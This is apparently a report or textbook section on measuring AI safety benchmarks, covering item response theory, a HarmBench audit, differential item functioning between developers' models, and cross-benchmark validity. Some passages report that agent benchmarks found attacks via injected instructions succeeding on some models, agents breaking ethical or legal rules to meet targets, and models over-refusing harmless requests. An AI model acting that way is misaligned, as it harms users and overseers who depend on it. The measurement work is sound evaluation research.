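A single ability produced every number in this table, even though the two columns' average pass rates are 55 points apart. The weakest model's two pass rates differ by 72 points and the strongest model's by 31, which could mislead an analyst into thinking the models have different profiles. The correlation between the columns could also mislead. It is 0.90 rather than 1, even though the table contains no noise, because the easier item's pass rate levels off near 100%.

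Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that under the 2PL, which gives each model a single ability, the models' chances of passing follow the same order on every item as long as all discriminations are positive. In that case, no choice of difficulties can explain why one model is more likely than another to pass the cybercrime item but less likely to pass the hate speech item. Researchers can look for such reversals more directly in AI models than in people, who remember questions, because they can give a chatbot the same prompt hundreds of times and estimate each probability from the results.

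A reversal may also mean that an item is faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Sang Truong and colleagues (2025), who searched nine benchmarks for items with results that didn't fit the rest of the test. Of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark, experts confirmed as many as 42 as invalid, for reasons such as wrong answer keys. It's worth reading the odd items before concluding that they measure a new construct.

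The choice between the 1PL and the 2PL affects what an average score means. Under the 1PL, the number of items a model passes contains all the information about its ability, while under the 2PL it also matters which items the model passes, because some items distinguish between models more sharply than others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL on all eight.

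A third version, the 3PL, adds a minimum chance of passing, *c*:

P(pass) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a* × (θ − *b*))

The *c* parameter allows for lucky guesses in a multiple-choice exam, and a lenient judge might have a similar effect in a safety benchmark. The 3PL improved one measure of fit on only one of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest lenient judging as a plausible reason.

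An IRT model can fit pass rates well even if its assumption of a single ability is wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a one-ability 2PL to HarmBench and five other benchmarks, and the typical error in its predicted pass rate for an item was at most 0.04. But the fitting procedure can adjust each item's difficulty until the predicted pass rate matches the observed one. Testing for more than one ability requires checking which items the same models tend to fail, and pass rates don't include that information. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that safety may not be a single trait.

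### Adding more abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each AI model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them:

P(pass) = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + … + *d*)

The constant *d* is higher for easier items. Suppose model X has an ability of 1 on cybercrime and −1 on copyright, model Y has the reverse, and every item depends only on its own category's ability. On items with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, X passes 68% of the cybercrime items and 10% of the copyright items. These rates are reversed for Y, which can't happen if each model has only a single ability.

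Such a model can be exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory model, any item may depend on any ability, and an algorithm estimates the pattern from the responses without using the category labels. In a confirmatory model, the researcher decides in advance which ability each item depends on, for example by giving each harm category its own ability. The abilities can correlate, and a correlation close to 1 would mean that two categories are practically interchangeable. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) draws the same contrast between testing an already named construct and using the data to find out how many things a set of items measures.

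Confirmatory models test a taxonomy more directly, but they usually assume that each item depends on only one ability. A request for malware presented as a short story might depend on how an AI model handles both cybercrime and fiction. A confirmatory model will also often fit the data better than a one-ability model even if its labels are only roughly right, because labels that overlap with the true grouping capture part of it. To show that harm categories are the right grouping, researchers have to compare them with other ways of dividing the same items.

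### Comparing the fits

Adding abilities always lets a statistical model fit its own data at least as well, provided the fitting works properly. Researchers therefore need a measure that doesn't reward complexity for its own sake. One approach is to hide some of the responses, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones:

log-loss = −(average of ln(probability given to what actually happened))

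In the earlier table, the strongest model has a 0.68 chance of passing the cybercrime item. The log-loss for that prediction is −ln(0.68), or 0.39, if the model passes and −ln(0.32), or 1.14, if it fails. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives a log-loss of 0.69.

Two other measures use the same data for fitting and testing but add a penalty for complexity:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln(*L*)

BIC = *k* × ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

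*L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed responses, *k* is the number of estimated quantities, and *n* is the sample size. A lower BIC is again better. BIC penalises extra estimated quantities more heavily than AIC in all but tiny samples. In the item-level fits by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, BIC favoured two dimensions, while AIC kept improving up to the largest model, which had about 25,000 estimated quantities.

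### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues used these methods in October 2026 to test whether safety benchmarks measure a construct they call harmful refusal, the tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. Harmful refusal is a good candidate for a real construct because developers train models to refuse such requests.

Stewart and colleagues took their data from HELM Safety, which had complete results for 81 models. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. They set aside three as saturated because average pass rates were between 92% and 94%: Anthropic's red-team prompts, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, which left enough variation to analyse.

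They kept 398 of HarmBench's 400 items. The benchmark's makers label each item both by the type of request and by the kind of harm:

- **Request type:** 199 standard items ask for something harmful directly, 99 contextual items embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items ask for protected text.
- **Harm domain:** 100 items concern copyright, 67 cybercrime, 65 misinformation, 63 illegal activities, 56 chemical or biological harm, 25 harassment and 22 general harm.

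The 100 copyright items are the same in both schemes. Most of the other domains include both standard and contextual items.

The researchers hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each IRT model to the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. The table shows the average results.

| IRT model | Estimated quantities | Held-out log-loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability, 1PL | 479 | 0.330 | 17,158 | 21,066 |
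| One ability, 2PL | 877 | 0.470 | 25,806 | 32,961 |
| One ability, 3PL | 1,275 | 0.322 | 17,600 | 28,001 |
| Two abilities, exploratory 2PL | 1,754 | 0.287 | 16,112 | 30,421 |
| Three request types, 1PL | 641 | 0.263 | 13,881 | 19,110 |
| Three request types, 2PL | 1,039 | 0.258 | 13,707 | 22,183 |
| Seven harm domains, 2PL | 1,363 | 0.255 | 13,961 | 25,080 |

The best one-ability model had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the model with three request types. The request-type model had a lower log-loss in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067. Complexity doesn't explain its advantage, because it estimates fewer quantities than the one-ability 3PL. Stewart and colleagues fitted each model from 20 random starting points per split, and the worst request-type fit still beat the best one-ability fit.

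Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. A single ability, together with the properties of each item, therefore accounts for most of the improvement over that baseline. One ability is still too few, since adding the request types raises the typical probability given to the correct outcome from about 72% to 77%.

The exploratory models don't show how many abilities there are, because log-loss was between 0.282 and 0.287 for every number from two to ten. An earlier check of the correlations between items found more dimensions than one factor plus noise should produce. Stewart and colleagues treat that check only as a first screen, which is wise because unequal difficulty can distort such correlations.

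The 2PL result for one ability, 0.470, is suspicious. The 1PL is a special case of the 2PL in which all discriminations are equal, so a well-fitted 2PL must fit the training data at least as well as the 1PL. But removing the penalties from the published AIC values leaves a misfit of about 24,050 for the 2PL and 16,200 for the 1PL. The fitting procedure, or its prior assumptions, must have kept the 2PL far from its best fit. The exploratory model with three abilities also fits the training data worse than the request-type model, even though the request-type model is a special case of it.

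For this reason, the drop from 0.470 to about 0.28 in the exploratory results shouldn't count as evidence for a second ability. Comparing the two 1PL models is safer because they have the fewest quantities to estimate. Between them, the log-loss falls from 0.330 to 0.263, and both AIC and BIC favour three request types over a single ability. The main conclusion therefore still holds, although a better one-ability 2PL might have narrowed the gap.

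### Copyright and everything else

Much of the separation comes from copyright. In the request-type model, standard and contextual abilities correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated at 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. In the harm-domain model, correlations among the domains other than copyright were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright's correlations with those domains ranged from 0.34 to 0.64.

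Stewart and colleagues argue that the copyright items mostly test memorisation, which would explain these low correlations, but HELM's scoring makes that explanation less certain. HELM has AI judges rate the responses instead of checking them for the protected text. A judge may not have memorised the original text well enough to tell an accurate passage from an invented one. If so, the copyright factor could partly reflect which models attempt the task, or how the judges treat failed attempts.

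To see whether copyright explained the whole result, the researchers removed those 100 items and compared a one-ability 2PL with a 2PL that had separate abilities for standard and contextual items. The log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two, and the two-ability model did better in all five splits. This improvement of 0.015 is about a quarter of the original 0.064, although the two comparisons use different one-ability models. It raises the typical probability given to the correct outcome by about one percentage point.

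Something other than copyright and difficulty therefore separates the remaining items, but the effect is small. Stewart and colleagues avoid claiming that standard and contextual refusal are two constructs. They differ in how somebody phrases a request, so the distinction could also be a method effect. For example, some models might struggle to spot the harmful part of any long prompt, whatever its topic.

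### Topic or type of request?

The comparison between the two sets of labels bears most directly on whether harm categories are distinct. Predictions using the seven harm domains had a log-loss of 0.255, and those using the three request types had a log-loss of 0.258. The difference of 0.003 is half the standard deviation of either result across the five splits (0.006). Knowing an item's harm domain, such as misinformation or chemical weapons, helped predict a model's response only slightly more than knowing whether the request was standard, contextual or about copyright.

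The harm-domain model also needs 324 more estimated quantities for its small advantage, because it gives each of the 81 models four extra abilities. The request-type model has the better AIC and BIC. Sorting the same items by request type is simpler and does about as well as sorting them by harm domain. An analyst who had compared the harm-domain model only with a single-ability model, which it clearly beats, might have concluded that HarmBench's taxonomy was correct.

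Even this comparison may make the harm domains look more distinct than they are, because both sets of labels separate the same 100 copyright items from the rest, which is the clearest division in the data. A better test of the other six domains would leave out the copyright items and compare those domains with the standard and contextual types and with six random groups of the same sizes. If the random groups did nearly as well as the real domains, there would be little reason to think that models respond to those domains differently.

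These results are unsurprising given the high correlations between the domains. When two abilities correlate at 0.8, a model's results in one domain are a good guide to its results in the other, so a separate ability adds little information. Separate abilities are also harder to estimate precisely, because the harm-domain model must estimate each model's ability on harassment from 25 items and on general harm from 22. The request-type model can pool all 199 standard items, whatever their topic, which gives a much steadier estimate. The result also agrees fairly well with the single dominant factor that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiJail.

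Domain scores can still be useful for judging a particular model when the domains are highly correlated. If abilities in two domains correlate at 0.75, models with the same ability in one still differ in the other, with about two-thirds of the spread found across all models. A few models could therefore be much weaker on chemical weapons than their other scores suggest. A buyer would want to know about those models even if separate domain scores hardly improved predictions on average.

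### Items that favour one developer

The audit's other test compares developers by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is easier for one group than for another even when the groups are matched on ability. A difference in raw pass rates isn't enough to show DIF, because one group may be better at what the test measures.

In the teaching chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs illustrates the distinction with a 31-item maths test taken by 755 girls and women and 745 boys and men. On one item, the male pass rate was 7.6 percentage points higher, but the difference was negligible once test-takers were matched on total score. On another, the female pass rate was only 3.1 points higher, yet the item showed moderate DIF, so comparing raw pass rates would have singled out the wrong item.

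The usual method, Mantel–Haenszel, sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band:

odds ratio = sum of (*AD* ÷ *N*) ÷ sum of (*BC* ÷ *N*)

In each band, *A* and *B* are the numbers of passes and failures in one group, *C* and *D* are the passes and failures in the other, and *N* is the total. An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same odds of passing the item when compared within bands.

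DIF can reveal a hidden second ability. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of cybercrime and copyright items. Developer A's models pass 80% of the cybercrime items and 60% of the copyright items, and developer B's models do the reverse. Every model has a total score of 70%, so matching on the total puts them all in one band. Within that band, the odds of passing a cybercrime item are 4 to 1 for A's models and 1.5 to 1 for B's, an odds ratio of about 2.7. With enough models, every item would show DIF because the total score combines two abilities, even though no item is faulty.

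Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using three ability bands. They simulated 5,000 response matrices with no DIF and flagged an item only if its result was more extreme than every result in 95% of the simulations. This strict cutoff limits false alarms across hundreds of items. They also ran a logistic regression test, which doesn't divide ability into bands.

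| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall HarmBench ability | 13 | 17 |
| Ability within request type | 1 | 2 |
| Ability within harm domain | 2 | 5 |

When the researchers matched models within each request type, the number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1. Matching within harm domains left 2, both about cybercrime. These drops would be expected if the overall score combined several abilities and the two developers' models had different strengths and weaknesses across them.

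The developers' average pass rates were similar, at 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic. Closed models and those whose weights are mostly open had very different averages, at 77.6% and 50.7%, but no item in that comparison passed the strict cutoff for DIF. As in the maths test, groups can differ widely in average score without detectable DIF, or show DIF despite nearly equal averages.

The fall from 13 to 1 overstates the change. Stewart and colleagues also report results with a looser cutoff, which should flag about 5% of the 398 items, or about 20, by chance. It flagged 94 items with overall matching and 50 with matching by request type, which is still well above 20. Treating related models as independent could explain some of the excess, but real differences between the developers could also contribute.

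The researchers say the result doesn't prove that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave alike. Their main reason is that they estimated each ability from the same items they were testing for DIF. In the invented example, developer A's models really are better at refusing cybercrime requests. Matching models on their cybercrime scores would remove the flags by treating that difference as a difference in ability. Briggs describes an extreme case in which every item is biased against a group, so matching on the test's own score can't distinguish the bias from lower ability.

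There are also only 11 Anthropic models across the three bands, fewer than four per band on average, so the test could easily miss a real difference. Models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the number of flags. Stewart and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to these models and this way of matching them.

DIF can be far more widespread when the groups differ more obviously. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated ability tests with their English originals. On average, it found DIF in 48.3% of items in MGSM, a maths test, and 31.8% of items in MMLU, a general knowledge test. The HarmBench audit flagged only 3.3% of items even with overall matching, but its cutoff and sample differ too much for a close comparison.

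### Two judges and a strict cutoff

The audit's results depend on how the responses were scored. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rated each response on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top rating. A polite refusal that one judge marked down slightly therefore counts as a failure, as does a full set of instructions for making a weapon.

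This rule could affect the number of abilities found as well as the pass rate. A long scenario gives a model more chances to help with a harmless part of the request while refusing the rest. If judges often give such answers the second-highest rating, contextual items could separate from standard ones partly because of the cutoff. The researchers acknowledge that another cutoff might give different results and that they didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method. They considered a statistical model that keeps all the rating levels, but chose the simpler one because the extra levels would require estimating more quantities from the same 81 AI models.

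Having only 81 models for 398 items is a problem. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four fitting methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. They found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item properties when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. Stewart and colleagues used one of the four methods, variational inference. This makes the poor fit of the one-ability 2PL less surprising. It is also a reason to put more trust in the broad comparison of one ability with several than in any single item's difficulty or the exact correlation between two domains.

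The researchers hid individual responses rather than whole models, so each IRT model was fitted to about 80% of an AI model's answers before predicting the rest. It was also fitted to answers from closely related models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. An extra ability could therefore improve predictions by capturing response patterns specific to one family of models, and those patterns might not appear in another developer's next release. Hiding all the models from one developer at a time would test this. The newest models in the data date from November 2025, so repeating the analysis with current models would also show whether HarmBench still separates them or has become saturated like the other three datasets.

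## Comparing benchmarks that share a category with benchmarks that do not

HarmBench alone can't show whether a category measures the same thing across benchmarks, because one team chose its prompts and one procedure scored them. A stronger test is whether benchmarks that different teams built for the same category agree more closely than benchmarks for different categories. Researchers then have to separate the effect of a shared category from that of a shared format.

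### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For safety benchmarks, the traits are harm categories and the methods are formats, such as multiple-choice questions or free responses that an AI judge scores.

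In this invented example, researchers test hate speech and fraud in both formats. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Hate, multiple choice | Fraud, multiple choice | Hate, free response | Fraud, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, multiple choice | (0.80) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fraud, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.80) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hate, free response | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80) | 0.70 |
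| Fraud, free response | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

Tests of the same category in different formats correlate at 0.30. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) set out Campbell and Fiske's criteria in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*. Under these criteria, this correlation should be higher than two others. It is higher than the 0.20 between tests that share neither category nor format, but well below the 0.70 between tests of different categories in the same format. A third criterion is that the categories should relate to one another in a similar pattern whatever the format, which takes at least three categories to check. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies Campbell and Fiske's matrix to ergonomics, adds that the reliabilities should be the highest values in the table, as they are here.

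The numbers come from splitting the variance in each score into four parts: 20% reflects a general tendency that affects all four tests, 10% reflects the category, 50% the format and 20% noise. Sharing a category therefore adds 0.10 to the correlation between two tests, and sharing a format adds 0.50.

A researcher who had only the free-response tests would find a correlation of 0.70 between hate and fraud, or 0.88 after correcting for noise, and the two categories would look almost identical. Another researcher, with a multiple-choice hate test and a free-response fraud test, would find a correlation of 0.20, or 0.25 after correction, and would probably call the categories distinct. The correction doesn't help either researcher, because it accounts only for random error, and the effect of format recurs every time a model takes the test.

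The methods also have to be really different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a multitrait-multimethod matrix to compare models' scores on a new questionnaire with those on a standard personality test. Both rely on self-report, so the scores could agree simply because models answer questionnaires in a consistent style. The study therefore also compared the self-reports with ratings of behaviour. It treated human ratings as the main standard because AI judges might share biases with the models they rate.

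### Two statistics and their thresholds

Few datasets cover every category in every format, so researchers often use statistics that need only one format. A popular one is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT:

HTMT = (average correlation between items from different categories) ÷ √(average correlation among items in category A × average correlation among items in category B)

Suppose cybercrime items correlate with one another at 0.40 on average, privacy items at 0.50, and cybercrime items with privacy items at 0.38. The HTMT ratio is then 0.38 ÷ √(0.40 × 0.50), or 0.85. Jörg Henseler and colleagues, who introduced HTMT in 2015, suggested cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.90, above which the two sets of items may not measure different things.

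Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT equals the ordinary correlation between two total scores, corrected for noise using standardised Cronbach's alpha as the reliability. Despite its name, it involves only one method. It also assumes that every item measures its construct equally well. In one of their simulations, each construct had three items, with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the true correlation between the constructs was 0.80. HTMT averaged 0.88, while factor analysis gave 0.80. Safety items are unlikely to meet the assumption, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination within each benchmark. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) offer a revised ratio that relaxes this assumption.

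Rönkkö and Cho recommend a confidence interval instead. The researcher fits a factor model with one factor per category, sets the variance of each factor to 1, and estimates the correlation between the factors. The verdict depends on the upper end of the 95% interval, or on the absolute value of the lower end if the correlation is negative:

| Upper end of the interval | Problem with telling the measures apart |
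|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | None found |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Marginal |
| 0.9 to 1 | Moderate |
| 1 or above | Severe |

Stewart and colleagues' estimate of 0.785 between standard and contextual refusal in HarmBench shows why the interval matters. With 81 independent models, sampling error alone would give an interval from about 0.68 to 0.86. The estimate is below 0.8, but the verdict would be "marginal" because the interval extends above 0.8. With 24 models, by the same approximation, the estimate would have to be below about 0.59 for a clean result. A study can therefore report a problem just because it tested few models.

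Any threshold is a convention. Rönkkö and Cho based theirs on how earlier researchers had interpreted correlations. Almost everyone treated values above 0.9 as a problem and values below 0.8 as acceptable, but they disagreed about values in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while another called grit and conscientiousness redundant at 0.84. Simulations can't identify a single best cutoff, because the answer depends on the simulation's design. Rönkkö and Cho compare their categories to the stages of high blood pressure, which divide a continuous scale at points that doctors find useful.

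They also give two examples in which a threshold would mislead. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet they are different attributes with different causes. Conversely, two thermometers, one working only above freezing and the other only below, would measure the same quantity but correlate at only about 0.45, because at any temperature one of them would read zero. Two refusal benchmarks could behave like this if one were so easy that only weak models failed it and the other so hard that only strong models passed.

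### Fifty-six benchmarks and eleven labels

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tests 53 language models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. It counts each combination of a dataset and a scoring rule as a benchmark, so OR-Bench supplies two, a refusal score on harmful prompts and an over-refusal score on harmless ones.

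To find benchmarks that should agree, they labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, giving similar descriptions the same label. Where HELM already had a category for a benchmark, they used that. The four capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The seven safety labels are refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (recognising unsafe text), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

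These labels are much broader than most harm categories. The refusal label covers all of HarmBench, from malware to harassment. "Unsafe behaviour" includes both a sycophancy test and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, although the two tests have little in common by definition. No label covers deception or manipulation. The study can therefore show whether refusal differs from bias, but not whether hate speech differs from fraud.

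Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis, which left 48. On four of the eight, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the scores depended on formatting. For example, the instructions for bAbI, a reasoning test, asked for one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north" for a route. On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

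### Weak agreement under the same safety label

Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between models' scores on every pair of benchmarks. Model rankings were fairly consistent across benchmarks with the same capability label, but often not across those with the same safety label. Many correlations within refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative. On average, correlations within a label were 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it isn't limited to older models.

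Noise could explain some of this gap if safety scores are less reliable than capability scores. The researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 1 and didn't correct the correlations for reliability. Repeated runs would show how much of the gap comes from noise.

Capability labels had a different problem. Apart from summarization, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed about as well as benchmarks with the same label. Two reasoning tests rank models similarly, but so do a reasoning test and a knowledge test. These labels therefore show convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

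Desai and colleagues also conclude that ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks may partly measure capability, because they correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Ignoring signs, their average correlation with capability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher than with benchmarks under other safety labels. The difference was 0.04 in the older models and 0.06 in the newer ones. This is reasonable evidence that the four labels don't belong to a common safety cluster, but weak evidence that the benchmarks are really capability tests.

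### One shared trait or two separate ones

Rankings use only total scores. For the 37 benchmarks with pass/fail results on each item, the researchers also tested whether a single trait, θ, was enough to predict a model's responses on two benchmarks. They compared a version of the 1PL that gives each model one θ for both benchmarks with a version that gives it a separate θ for each.

They took equal numbers of items from the two benchmarks and, as in the HarmBench audit, tested both versions on a hidden fifth of the responses. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They repeated this with ten random splits and calculated how much separate traits improved the AUC. A gain near zero means one trait predicts the responses about as well as two.

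| Benchmarks in the pair | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains look small partly because both versions include each item's difficulty, which accounts for much of their predictive accuracy. The gain from separate traits is nearly three times as large for two benchmarks with the same safety label as for two with the same capability label, which supports the result from the rankings.

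The published intervals are narrow, such as 0.0319 to 0.0326 for pairs with the same safety label. They come from resampling items while keeping the same 53 models, so they don't measure how much the gains would change with a different set of models.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Using separate traits for refusal and over-refusal produced the largest gain of any pair of labels in the table. Scores for answering harmless requests had an average rank correlation of −0.42 with refusal scores, in line with the negative correlations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

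The rankings are better evidence for this separation than the item-level test. The shared-trait version assumes that a model with more of the trait is more likely to pass every item on both benchmarks, so it can't describe two scores that move in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores to avoid this problem when comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't describe doing so for refusal and over-refusal. Without that reversal, separate traits would predict much better even if a single tendency to refuse everything determined both scores, because the shared trait would have the wrong sign for one of the benchmarks.

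A correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, so one tendency probably doesn't fully explain the results, although noise also pulls the correlation toward zero. The correlation was −0.51 in older models and −0.30 in newer ones, which might mean developers are getting better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Refitting the shared trait with the over-refusal scores reversed would test more fairly whether there are two traits.

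### When format matters more than the label

The bias benchmarks come closest to Campbell and Fiske's design because several of them score race and gender separately. If "gender bias" is a construct, the gender score from BBQ, a question-answering test of social stereotypes, should correlate with the gender score from another benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the same-group correlations must have averaged less than about 0.28.

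These real data have the same pattern as the invented matrix. A developer whose model scored poorly on gender in BBQ could not assume that another gender bias test would give a similar result.

Desai and colleagues then compared score formats using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two had the same label and whether they had the same format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with an AI judge. Format was about twice as strong a predictor as label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138, and both were statistically significant.

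When the researchers divided the formats into just two groups, AI-judged and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the label coefficient fell to −0.058. They interpret this to mean that using an AI judge makes benchmarks more alike than measuring the same concept does.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. AI judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so AI judging overlaps almost entirely with testing refusal. The large format coefficient could mean that AI judging makes scores more alike, or that refusal benchmarks agree with one another and differ from reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. The label coefficient might be low mainly because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks agree so well with each other.

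The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, supports the format explanation. Its model rankings were more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of free-response refusal tests, and its correlations with two reasoning benchmarks were about 0.5. But in the item-level analysis, separate traits predicted those same pairs noticeably better than a shared one. Desai and colleagues note this disagreement but don't resolve it. One benchmark isn't enough to determine how much format matters, so the 0.275 and 0.138 are best treated as a reason not to compare benchmarks without matching their formats.

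### A bias score that follows reasoning

The same correlations can show whether a benchmark has the wrong label. Desai and colleagues took a benchmark's average absolute correlation with the benchmarks under a proposed new label and subtracted its average absolute correlation with those under its current label. A positive difference favours the new label.

For BBQ's accuracy score, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it misread the passage, and the accuracy score counts both errors the same way. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from the study's sample that OpenAI reported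 for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Two features of the test make the result less decisive. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any label whose benchmarks agree well has an advantage over "bias". The result also covers only BBQ's accuracy score, not its separate bias score, which measures whether wrong answers lean toward stereotypes.

The researchers had good reason to suspect BBQ in advance because an earlier factor analysis had linked it to reasoning. They had less independent reason to suspect DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict people's incomes from attributes such as race, gender and education. It fitted the knowledge label better than the bias label by 0.14, but they chose that comparison after seeing its high correlations with knowledge benchmarks in the same data. As a check on the method, they tested OR-Bench's over-refusal score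 against three capability labels. It fitted its own label better each time, by at least 0.52.

### Twelve models and four agent benchmarks

Results for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, are even more mixed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm covers harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both cover prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in what the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

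They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. Across the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement. Recalculating W from the rounded published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which leads to the same conclusion.

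Some models' rankings reversed sharply between benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores of the eleven models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 40%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm, yet attacks on them in AgentDojo succeeded almost every time. These differences are much too large to be sampling noise. The models also ranked in similar orders across AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

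However, the finding concerns different categories and provides little evidence about whether tests of the same category agree. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent share a category, and ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent while the other scored 2%. The two tests could hardly agree when InjecAgent scores varied so little between models. The other pairs would be expected to disagree if the categories are distinct, as Wang and colleagues also stress in their eighteen-model audit of agent benchmarks.

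Li and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks measure independent dimensions of safety, but eleven models are too few to establish independence. The strongest pairwise relationship, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was negative and didn't remain significant after a correction for testing six pairs. A buyer can still conclude that a good AgentHarm score doesn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection.

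### Bad tests, broad concepts and composites

Weak agreement between benchmarks that share a label doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that safety concepts can have several aspects and depend on the user, the task and the standard applied. A benchmark may also be a formative composite, like the Apgar score, whose parts don't need to correlate. This is a fair defense, but without further evidence, someone could use it for any benchmark.

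Noise and format are the easiest explanations to check. Researchers can run each benchmark several times and correct the correlations for reliability. They can also write the same hate speech and fraud prompts in both multiple-choice and free-response form, which would replace the invented numbers in the matrix with real ones. If two benchmarks agree once their formats match, the original disagreement came from the difference in format.

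If a concept has several parts, the people who define it should be able to name them, and tests of the same part should agree across benchmarks. The race and gender scores did not agree across benchmarks. But demographic groups may be the wrong way to divide up bias. Filling gaps in a story with stereotypes and using race to predict incomes are different tasks, and a model could do one without the other. A better check would be whether two independently built tests of the same task agree.

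The composite defence explains why the parts of one benchmark may be unrelated, but two benchmarks that add up the same parts should agree, just as two midwives should give the same baby similar Apgar scores. If two bias benchmarks each average four unrelated kinds of bias with equal weights and equal variance, then without noise their scores will correlate at 1 if they cover the same four kinds, 0.5 if they share two, and 0 if they share none. Makers who list their parts and weights therefore commit themselves to a prediction about how strongly their benchmarks will correlate. If two benchmarks claim the same parts but correlate at only 0.1 after correction for noise, calling them composites doesn't explain the disagreement.

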